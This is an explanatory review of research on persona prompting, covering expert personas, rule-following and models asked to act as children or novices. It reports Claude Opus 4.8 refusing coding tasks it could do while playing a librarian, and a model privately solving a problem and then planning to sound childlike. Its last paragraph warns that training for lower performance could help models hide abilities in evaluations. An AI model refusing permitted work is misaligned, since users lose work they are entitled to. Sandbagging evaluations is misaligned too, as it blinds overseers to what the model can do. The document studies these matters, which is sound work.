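### Denoising, selection and generalization

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can outperform everyone who produced its data. They tested each with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world, so the researchers knew which facts each expert had right.

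*Skill denoising* is the vote described above. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model that always gave its most probable answer was right more than 80% of the time. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

*Skill selection* works when people write mostly about what they know. Suppose one chess player finds the good move in 90% of openings and 30% of endgames, and another does the reverse. Each is right 60% of the time on an equal mixture of openings and endgames. If both contribute equally to the data on each, a model trained on that data and sampled at temperature 1 is also right 60% of the time. If each contributes 80% of the data in their stronger area, the model is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time.

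This needs no low temperature, and it can work even when non-experts share the same misconceptions. The condition for two experts a and b is that the average of

(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)

over the test questions is above zero. Here r is how well each expert does on a question, and g is the share of the data on that question that comes from that expert. In the simulation, experts who each knew just 1% of the facts could together produce a model with almost perfect accuracy, provided there were enough of them and they kept to their own subjects.

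Selection probably contributed little to the chess result. If selection alone had been enough, the models trained on weak players should have outperformed them at a temperature of 1 too. Chess players can choose their openings, but they can't easily avoid the positions they play badly.

*Skill generalization* means answering questions that no single expert in the data could answer. For example, a model might be asked where a person's mother was born when one expert knows who the mother is and another knows her birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on single facts and on 80,000 combined facts that individual experts knew. On new combinations that required two experts' knowledge, the model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Varying the wording of the single facts raised its accuracy to 37%.

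Letting the model write down the intermediate step raised its accuracy to over 60%. Once it has named the mother, some expert could answer each remaining step, so the task becomes one of selection. Search helped Allie in a similar way, by using extra computation on intermediate steps that Allie had learned from human games to handle one at a time.

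## Expert personas in chat models

Chat models have no rating scale like the one in chess, so people ask for skill in words, typically by writing a sentence such as "You are an expert in math" in their message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. If the model estimates an author's skill from its context, this sentence should make it perform better, but it usually makes little difference on tests with right and wrong answers. It does make many models' answers to open-ended questions more detailed and specialized.

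Expert personas spread soon after the release of ChatGPT. ExpertPrompting (Xu and colleagues, 2023) has a language model describe the ideal expert for each request. For a question about deforestation, this might be an environmental scientist whose work has shaped forestry policy. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) lists ExpertPrompting among the studies that reported a benefit. But *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers and found that much of the early work had weak controls. Fifteen tested only OpenAI models, and some never compared prompts with and without a persona.

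### Three criteria for a useful persona

Luz de Araujo and colleagues set out what a persona should do before measuring what it does. They tested nine open-weight chat models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks covering facts, reasoning and math. They used three criteria:

- **Expertise advantage.** An expert in the task's field should do at least as well as the model with no persona. The measure is the expert's accuracy minus the accuracy without a persona.
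- **Robustness.** Irrelevant details should make no difference. The researchers gave the model one of 12 names or one of six favourite colours, took the worst result in each group and subtracted the accuracy without a persona.
- **Fidelity.** Personas with more education, a closer match to the subject or a narrower specialism should do better. The measure is Kendall's τ, which compares the expected ranking of the personas with the actual one:

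τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

Six levels of education make 15 pairs. If 12 of them come out in the expected order and three in reverse, τ is 0.6.

Expert personas mostly met the first criterion. Depending on the model and the type of expert, they helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Llama-3.1-70B did best. When the expert had a fairly focused field, it improved significantly on 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none. Gemma-2-27B did significantly worse on 22% of tasks and better on 11% when the expert had a very narrow field.

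The models often failed the second criterion. Mentioning a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by up to almost 30 percentage points, and such details had a statistically significant effect on 14% to 59% of tasks, usually a harmful one. The measure exaggerates the problem somewhat because it uses the worst of several results. If each of 12 names had an independent 2.5% chance of a falsely significant drop, 26% of tasks would show at least one. But chance can't explain the highest rates or the largest drops, and irrelevant details also lowered accuracy in a regression over all models and tasks. Larger models were no more robust. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant attributes helped only models with at least 70 billion parameters.

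Results on the third criterion were inconsistent. Accuracy in the largest Llama and Gemma models followed the stated level of education on 51% to 88% of tasks, but most other models showed no significant relationship. Specialism made no significant difference on 74% to 88% of tasks. On average, accuracy rose by 0.7 points for each step in education, 0.8 for each step in specialism and 0.2 for each step in how closely the expert's field matched the task. An expert persona in the right field therefore scored only about 0.4 points higher than one in an unrelated field. Real mathematicians and historians would differ by far more on a math test, so these models were hardly simulating the stated person's knowledge.

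Expert personas improved results most clearly when another model tailored them to each question. A fixed label such as "expert in biology" had no significant effect on average. For a sample problem about pizza size, the tailored persona was an expert in "computing the area of a circle", which included a hint about how to begin. A fair control would give the same hint without the persona, for example by saying that the problem involves the area of a circle.

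### Recalling knowledge and following instructions

Hu and colleagues propose that a persona's extra instructions interfere with recalling facts the model learned in predictive training. They also propose that a persona strengthens the habits of tone, format and refusal that the model learned in later training.

Their main evidence on knowledge comes from MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a persona of a few words and 66.3% with one of about 150 tokens. For open-ended work, they used MT-Bench, which has ten two-part questions in each of eight categories and uses another model to mark the answers out of ten. They report that personas lowered Qwen's coding score by 0.65 and raised its score for extracting information from text by the same amount, but their full results show a gain of only 0.20 for extraction.

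As a test of the proposal, the next table shows how each category score changed when the five models in those full results received the expert persona for that category. The two R1 models are small reasoning models.

| Category | Predicted | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Up | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −0.25 | −1.35 |
| Role play | Up | +0.10 | +1.08 | −1.55 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
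| Reasoning | Up | +0.40 | +0.50 | −1.55 | +1.00 | +0.95 |
| Extraction | Up | +0.20 | +1.65 | −2.73 | −0.81 | −0.10 |
| Science and engineering | Up | +0.60 | +0.47 | −0.95 | +0.40 | +0.07 |
| Math | Down | −0.15 | −0.17 | −2.95 | +0.05 | −0.70 |
| Coding | Down | −0.65 | −1.15 | −1.65 | +0.60 | +1.45 |
| Humanities | Down | −0.85 | −0.33 | −0.65 | +0.70 | −0.47 |

Qwen matches the prediction in all eight categories, but Hu and colleagues appear to have sorted the categories by looking at these results. Llama matches it in seven, which does support the prediction. Mistral got worse in every category, and its second-largest loss was in extraction. Across the four models other than Qwen, 17 of the 32 changes go in the predicted direction, and chance alone would give about 16. Hu and colleagues explain the R1 models separately, arguing that any long prompt activates the reasoning, coding and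 science skills that dominated those models' extra training.

Each category has only ten questions, so many of these changes could also be noise. Qwen's two coding scores have margins of error of 0.58 and 1.0, so the drop of 0.65 is not reliable. Deleting Qwen's default system prompt raised its writing score by 0.90, nine times as much as the writing expert persona did.

The loss on MMLU is much better established, because the test is large and all five models got worse. It is less clear that the models had trouble recalling facts. They didn't write answers, and were scored on the probabilities they gave to the letters A, B, C and D. With a persona, Llama's score on social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below random guessing, yet the same persona left it with 68.0% on a mixed group of other subjects. A problem with choosing letters would explain this better than lost knowledge.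 The persona for both groups was also a "genuinely helpful assistant" rather than an expert.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found no comparable general loss when they had models write out their answers to tests that included a harder version of MMLU. Their models included Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the loss that Hu and colleagues measured may therefore be specific to their scoring method.

Safety tests give some support to the other half of the proposal. A "safety monitor" persona raised Qwen's refusal rate on 79 harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. But the persona's description included an instruction to keep firm boundaries against harmful content, so the increase mainly shows that the model followed that instruction.

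### Code: personas, examples and signatures

In *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024) compared personas with other additions to a prompt. They took 221 functions from real Python projects and wrote 32 prompts for each, using every combination of five additions. The resulting dataset, CodePromptEval, has 7,072 prompts. They ran it three times each on GPT-4o, Llama3-70B and the 22-billion-parameter Mistral Small. They counted code smells only in functions that passed their tests. The table shows the three additions most relevant here.

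| Addition to the prompt | Correctness | Code smells |
|---|---|---|
| Signature (the function's name and inputs) | Higher | More |
| Two examples of an input and its output | Higher, though not significantly for Mistral | More |
| Persona of a developer who follows best practice | No significant change | Fewer |

The choice of additions mattered less than Khojah and colleagues expected. GPT-4o solved 57.5% of the tasks with the best combination, a signature plus examples, and 47.1% with the worst, an instruction to think step by step. The persona's effect on code smells is weak evidence of greater skill, because the persona text included instructions to avoid code smells and write clean, simple code.

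A test on two leading models from mid-2026 found no gain in correctness either. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 personas several paragraphs long and had them attempt 12 coding tasks five times each. The researchers, who work at a security company, registered their main hypotheses in advance. The table shows the average share of test cases that the code passed.

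| Persona | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Thorough senior engineer | 86.9% | 95.7% |
| Minimalist start-up engineer | 89.7% | 96.0% |
| Research librarian | 67.1% | 94.5% |

Both models did so well without a persona that the test could hardly have detected an improvement. The engineer personas did change Opus's style, and its answers were 30% shorter with the minimalist and 16% longer with the thorough engineer.

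The librarian persona was a control that didn't mention coding, but 55 of Opus's 60 answers included a disclaimer that it was a librarian or otherwise not a programmer, and 12 of the 60 contained no code. If those 12 scored zero, the other 48 averaged about 84%, so refusals, rather than worse code, account for roughly two-thirds of the drop. Salomon and colleagues noticed this behaviour only after the experiment, so they present it as exploratory. GPT-5.5 never refused or added such a disclaimer.

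### Open-ended answers

Many people use expert personas for advice and explanations, where accuracy is only part of what makes an answer good. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and technology, and another model scored the answers out of five. The best persona condition, in which software picked a suitable expert for each question, raised the score for depth from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy fell slightly, from 4.05 to 4.01, and the overall average barely changed. The personas slightly improved answers to requests for advice but worsened explanations, where plain language matters more.

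In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) used tasks from real conversations in which people had given a chat model a role. They wrote two versions of each task, identical except for the role, and added one to three rules that software could check, such as a ban on commas. A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five turns. The study covers about 1,340 pairs of conversations for each of eight models, five of which appear below. A large Qwen model scored the depth of expertise from 1 to 5 using a checklist for each task.

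| Model | Depth, no persona | Depth, persona | All rules followed, no persona | All rules followed, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 | 4.20 | 84.5% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 | 3.83 | 78.4% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 | 3.80 | 89.4% | 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 | 3.25 | 74.9% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.99 | 2.04 | 89.0% | 58.9% |

One task was to find a way to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a persona, the model described a generic data-analysis pipeline. With the words "as a data scientist" added to the prompt, its response included a warning that giving a lot of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The persona helped to elicit knowledge the model already had.

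Part of the gain in depth came with longer answers. When the two answers in a pair were similar in length, the average gain for the Qwen models fell from 0.97 to 0.46. The gain also depended on the judge. On a sample of 200 pairs, three judges' scores showed gains of 0.28 to 0.37, but Claude Opus 4.8's scores showed a gain of only 0.05. The judges' scores also differed on whether personas made answers more or less correct.

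Three people applied the same checklists to 100 pairs of answers without knowing which answers came from a persona. Their depth scores correlated with the main judge's at 0.84 to 0.89. This agreement supports the scoring, but the check didn't measure which answers ordinary readers would prefer.

The loss in rule-following was much larger, and measuring it did not depend on a model's judgement. In one task, the user wanted a search pattern for German salary data and banned commas from the reply. Without a persona, the model gave only the pattern. With an "analyst" persona, it added an explanation that contained commas, but longer answers explain little of the overall loss.

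With a persona, each of the eight models followed every rule in 52% to 60% of cases, although they ranged from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4. We would expect a wider spread if ability mainly determined the result. Some of the rules may be hard to reconcile with the roles.

### Why the gains are small

One explanation is that chat training has already given the model a highly skilled character, so a persona adds little. In the earlier example with three types of programmer, a fully trusted "careful author" label cuts the bug rate from 26% to 5%. If training had already put 95% of the weight on careful authors and the rest on ordinary ones, the rate would start at 5.75%, and the same label would lower it by less than one percentage point. Karvonen's chess model similarly gained little from the skill vector in normal games, where it was already predicting good players.

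Research on other prompting methods gives some indirect support for this. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, reused most of CodePromptEval to compare older and newer models, but left out personas. Methods such as worked examples and step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5, and sometimes made GPT-4o's results worse. Rudyk and colleagues suggest that newer models have learned to do by default what such prompts used to add. But Qwen2.5 still benefited substantially from some of these methods, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model family.

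The results on depth fit this explanation poorly. If a strong default character left no room for improvement, the models with the shallowest default answers should have gained the most. Llama-3.3-70B had by far the shallowest and gained almost nothing, while Qwen3.5-397B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 started at nearly the same level as each other and only Qwen improved. A direct test would compare the effect of the same expert persona on a model before and after chat training, but all the models in these persona studies had already had some chat training.

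A second possibility is that a stated role is weak evidence of skill because anyone can type it, much like an unreliable "careful author" label. This would explain why a persona with expertise in the wrong field did almost as well as one with expertise in the right field. A sample of work is harder to fake, and buggy samples made Codex write worse code. CodePromptEval doesn't compare the two, because its examples are inputs and outputs rather than samples of a programmer's code. A fair test would compare a stated role with several functions that a skilled programmer wrote to solve unrelated problems.

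Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour as a librarian counts against this second explanation, at least for that model. It refused work it could do because of a single stated identity, so it clearly didn't disregard the role as unreliable. Chat training teaches models to treat a system prompt as instructions, and a role can work as an instruction even if it is poor evidence. GPT-5.5 wrote the code anyway, which fits the second explanation better, though it may just have put the user's request ahead of the role.

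The third explanation, that many tests depend on information no role can supply, has the best support for code. One task in CodePromptEval is to write a function to "convert nanoseconds to a time in fixed format". The hidden tests require a particular format and an optional time zone, and even an excellent programmer would have to guess both. A signature shows the time zone input, and two examples show the format. Without a signature, the models often failed because they got the number or order of the inputs wrong.

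The same reasoning applies to factual tests, since telling a model that it is a historian doesn't give it any new information about history. It also explains why personas can add depth without improving accuracy. A role can lead a model to include information it already has but would otherwise leave out, as in the sepsis example.

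## Asking a model to act as a child, a student or a novice

A novice persona could in principle reduce a model's ability, even though an expert persona can't give it knowledge it lacks. Subtracting the skill vector made Karvonen's chess model play far worse. But most capable chat models keep nearly all their ability when a prompt asks them to act as weak students.

### Personas aged 2 to 20

*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) tested models that were asked to answer as people of different ages. In one test, the chat model Vicuna-13B made ten choices between two options with different average rewards, seeing the results of its earlier choices each time. Rewards rose with the persona's age up to 20, but did not differ significantly between 20 and 60. Younger personas explored more, while older ones more often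 chose the option with the higher average reward so far. Psychologists have found a similar difference between children and adults.

In another test, a model playing different personas described 196 types of car in about 45 words each, without naming them, and an image model matched photographs to the descriptions. When ChatGPT wrote the descriptions, the image model identified about 4% of the cars with a 2-year-old persona and 54.9% with a 20-year-old persona. A car mechanic persona did about twice as well on cars as an ornithologist persona, and the reverse was true for birds.

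Salewski and colleagues also had Vicuna answer the MMLU questions under expert personas. It did best as an expert in the question's exact subject, less well as an expert in a related subject, and worst as an expert in an unrelated field. The studies of expert personas described earlier found a much smaller benefit from matching the persona to the field.

The car result for the two-year-old persona may reflect style rather than a lack of knowledge. A model that can describe a car in detail may still use a toddler's words when playing a two-year-old, which gives the image model little to match. The result for the two options is harder to explain by style, because the model could answer only "1" or "2".

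### Students at a stated level

Later studies used school and professional exams, where wording matters less. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models to take four exams as a weak, average or strong student. The exams covered medicine, English reading, and the verbal and math parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. By a count of their results, the weak-student prompt lowered the score in 47 of 84 cases and raised it in 35. GPT-4.1's score on the verbal SAT questions rose from 88.8% to 91.5%. However, the prompts included little detail about what a weak student can do, so the models had no exact level to match.

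In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) asked 11 models to answer 489 multiple-choice questions as an average American student in grade 4, 8 or 12. This sets a clearer target, because a perfect simulation would score at the 50th percentile of real students. The table shows the percentiles for some of the models on the grade 4 questions.

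| Model | Math, no role | Math, as a fourth-grader | Reading, no role | Reading, as a fourth-grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 98.9 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6 | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.0 | 44.7 | 99.7 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.7 | 58.9 | 94.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 | 18.5 | 98.2 | 5.2 |

The role barely affected o3-mini, while Qwen2.5-7B's reading score fell too far, almost to the level of random guessing, which is at percentile 4.1. GPT-3.5 Turbo came fairly close to the target in reading but fell to percentile 11.7 on grade 8 math. No combination of model and prompt worked across both subjects and all grades. Srivatsa and colleagues marked answers only as right or wrong, so their scores don't show whether the models made the same mistakes as students.

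In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) used about 72,000 answers to questions about short texts, given by 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, so they could compare difficulty question by question. The pupils got 68.7% right. Six models asked to play a typical fifth-grader got between 95.6% and 98.5%, even though the prompt mentioned that the student might not always answer correctly.

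Balog and Bakken then told two of the models to aim for a score of 65% to 70%. Llama-3.3-70B still scored about 96%, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within about seven points of the pupils' average. To see whether the same questions were hard for Gemini and the pupils, they ranked the questions by difficulty for each. The correlation between the rankings was 0.32, compared with 0.85 between two groups of real pupils.

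Even the correlation of 0.32 is weak evidence that the model and pupils make similar mistakes, because random guessing did just as well. This is probably because the questions varied in format. Some required ticking exactly the right set of boxes, which is hard for pupils and nearly impossible to guess, while others were true-or-false.

### What a lower score can hide

Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and a real novice correctly answers 45 of the easy ones and 15 of the hard ones. The table compares this novice with four simulations by a model that would normally score 97%.

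| Test-taker | Easy questions | Hard questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real novice | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Simulation that matches the novice | 88% | 32% | 60% |
| Simulation that spoils 38% of its right answers at random | 61% | 59% | 60% |
| Simulation that refuses 39 of the hard questions | 98% | 22% | 60% |
| Simulation that changes only its style | 98% | 96% | 97% |

Three of the simulations match the novice's overall score, but only one matches the novice's profile. A change of style can also lower the score if the test depends on wording, as it did with the car descriptions. The simulation that matches the profile might still choose different wrong answers from the novice, so a full comparison has to include the wrong answers.

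In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) found clear examples of changed style and of refusal. They gave three small reasoning models 1,568 multiple-choice questions, from elementary school to A-level, the British exams taken at about 18. The models played six roles, from kindergartener to university teacher. When the prompt specified only the role, overall accuracy was nearly the same for every role. As kindergarteners, the models still got 73% to 86% of the A-level questions right.

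In one case, Qwen3.5-4B had to find a factor of x⁴ − x³ − 11x² + 5x + 30 while playing a kindergartener. It wrote in its reasoning that a real kindergartener couldn't do this. It then solved the problem by substituting values for x, and planned how to make the answer sound childlike. In its final answer, it called the problem a "math puzzle" but included the full calculation and the correct factor, x + 2.

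Sarapat and colleagues suppressed such answers by adding strict rules and writing the opening of the model's reasoning, including a statement that it wouldn't try questions beyond its role. Accuracy on A-level questions in the kindergarten role fell to between 2% and 6%. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model must have mostly refused to answer, which counted as wrong. Qwen now replied that the polynomial question was too hard and gave no answer.

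The same method lowered OLMo-3-7B's accuracy on questions its roles should have been able to answer, from 88% to 51% averaged over the roles. Adding a description of what each role knows raised it only to 68%. Qwen did better with a simple instruction to answer "idk" when a question was beyond the role. Its accuracy on questions above the role's level fell from 90% to 43%, while its accuracy on suitable questions stayed at 92%.

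### Why imitating ignorance can take knowledge

A model can imitate some mistakes without working out the right answer, as long as it knows the faulty rule behind them. For example, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one will write 182 − 125 = 63 instead of 57. A model that follows the same rule will, like the child, get this problem wrong and 187 − 125 right.

A request for a general level, such as "an average fourth-grader", doesn't supply a faulty rule, so the model has to judge which questions the student would miss and what the student would answer instead. In their most detailed prompt, Srivatsa and colleagues told the model to consider whether the student would succeed and, if not, to choose the most likely wrong answer. The model can reliably choose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question only if it recognizes the right one and avoids it.

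In that case the model knows things the character doesn't, so a low score in a novice role is weak evidence about what the model could do without the role. Qwen's reasoning about the polynomial shows directly that it can do more than the character it plays.

Sometimes a simulation is realistic because the model is weak. Mistral-7B was already near the 64th percentile in grade 4 math without playing a student. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), which simulated whole classes of students at four levels, found that models that were worse at math matched real students' success rates better. Llama-3.3-70B solved 92% of the problems but simulated students relatively poorly.

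*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models trained only to predict text, like chat models, struggle to "unknow" things when playing a less educated person. They make many typical human errors, but usually less often than people do. This is evidence against a simple division in which only chat models fail to drop fully to a character's level.

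### Knowledge that comes back in conversation

A simulated student may start with the right mistake and then lose it. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, gave seven models a math problem and a student's wrong answer, then added one of three kinds of feedback. It addressed the student's actual misconception, addressed a different one, or said only that the answer was wrong. If F is the share of cases in which the model switches to the right answer, their score is

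F(relevant) − ½ × [F(irrelevant) + F(generic)]

A student who changes the answer only after relevant feedback scores 1. On arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B changed its answer 91% of the time after relevant feedback, 89% after irrelevant feedback and 73% after generic feedback, for a score of 0.10. The models seemed to solve the problem again as soon as anyone objected. However, the models had to infer the misconception from the wrong answer, and a real student might also find a mistake after hearing that the answer is wrong.

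A model can still show too much knowledge when its prompt spells out the pupil's misconception. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied 130 conversations in which teachers practised on simulated pupils, each with a written profile of what the pupil knew and believed. They chose only conversations with at least one departure from the profile. In the two scenarios that used GPT-5.3-chat, about 79% and 66% of the departures showed too much knowledge or self-awareness.

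Xu and colleagues then gave several models the same situations again. On subtraction, GPT-5.3-chat broke its profile in 62% of cases when given only the teacher's last question, and in 70% to 90% when also given the conversation. More capable models generally kept to the profile better, which seems to conflict with the reading test, where they were even less realistic. A detailed profile gives a strong model instructions it can follow, whereas "act like a fifth-grader" leaves it to work out the limits. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and in conversations GPT-5.5 broke the profile slightly more often with high reasoning effort than with none.

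Asking a character what it knows is a poor way to check whether the model is ignoring its own knowledge. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026), two GPT-5.6 models played people who had never heard of certain real products or works. The characters never claimed to know them, but still rated well-regarded ones above their matched counterparts.

### Methods that improve the match

The most direct way to keep a model from using knowledge its character lacks is to withhold that knowledge. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, found that characters played by 11 open-weight models often used remarks they couldn't have heard, 72 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. Most of the models could correctly state what the character had perceived. Giving a model only what its character had observed stopped it from using the other remarks.

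Balog and Bakken applied a similar idea to reading. A model picked four facts from the text, and the software then removed the text before the model answered. This reduced the gap between Llama-3.3-70B's score and the pupils' average from 27.9 points to 3.7. Picking the facts partly at random worked about as well, so the limit itself seems to matter more than the choice of facts. But the correlation with the pupils' difficulty ranking was between 0.20 and 0.37 for the six models, around the level of random guessing. The method therefore makes the models miss about as many questions as the pupils do, but there is no good evidence that they miss the questions pupils find hard.

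Withholding text can't remove arithmetic or chess knowledge that a model has already learned, so other researchers train models on mistakes. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, generated wrong answers paired with the misconceptions behind them. Training on these pairs made a model better at predicting the wrong answer a given misconception would produce. Do and colleagues trained models on artificial examples of students who gave up a mistake only after relevant feedback. This raised the feedback score by up to 0.56, but the examples reflect how the researchers think a student should respond rather than how real students did.

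Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, trained simulators on records of real learners. For chess, they trained a model on 100,000 records from 100 players, then made a separate copy for each of 30 other players and trained it on 1,000 of that player's records. The copies predicted the player's exact move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 prompted to play the same person and 45% for Maia2, a chess model that takes a player's skill level into account. The simulators also beat GPT-5.4 in English writing and math.

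The chess score counts both good and bad moves, so it doesn't isolate how well the simulators reproduce mistakes. The simulators also followed a tutor's correction 91% of the time, which Yang and colleagues count as a success whether or not the real player would have accepted it. Sarapat and colleagues warn that training models to perform at a lower level on request could also make it easier for them to hide their abilities in evaluations.
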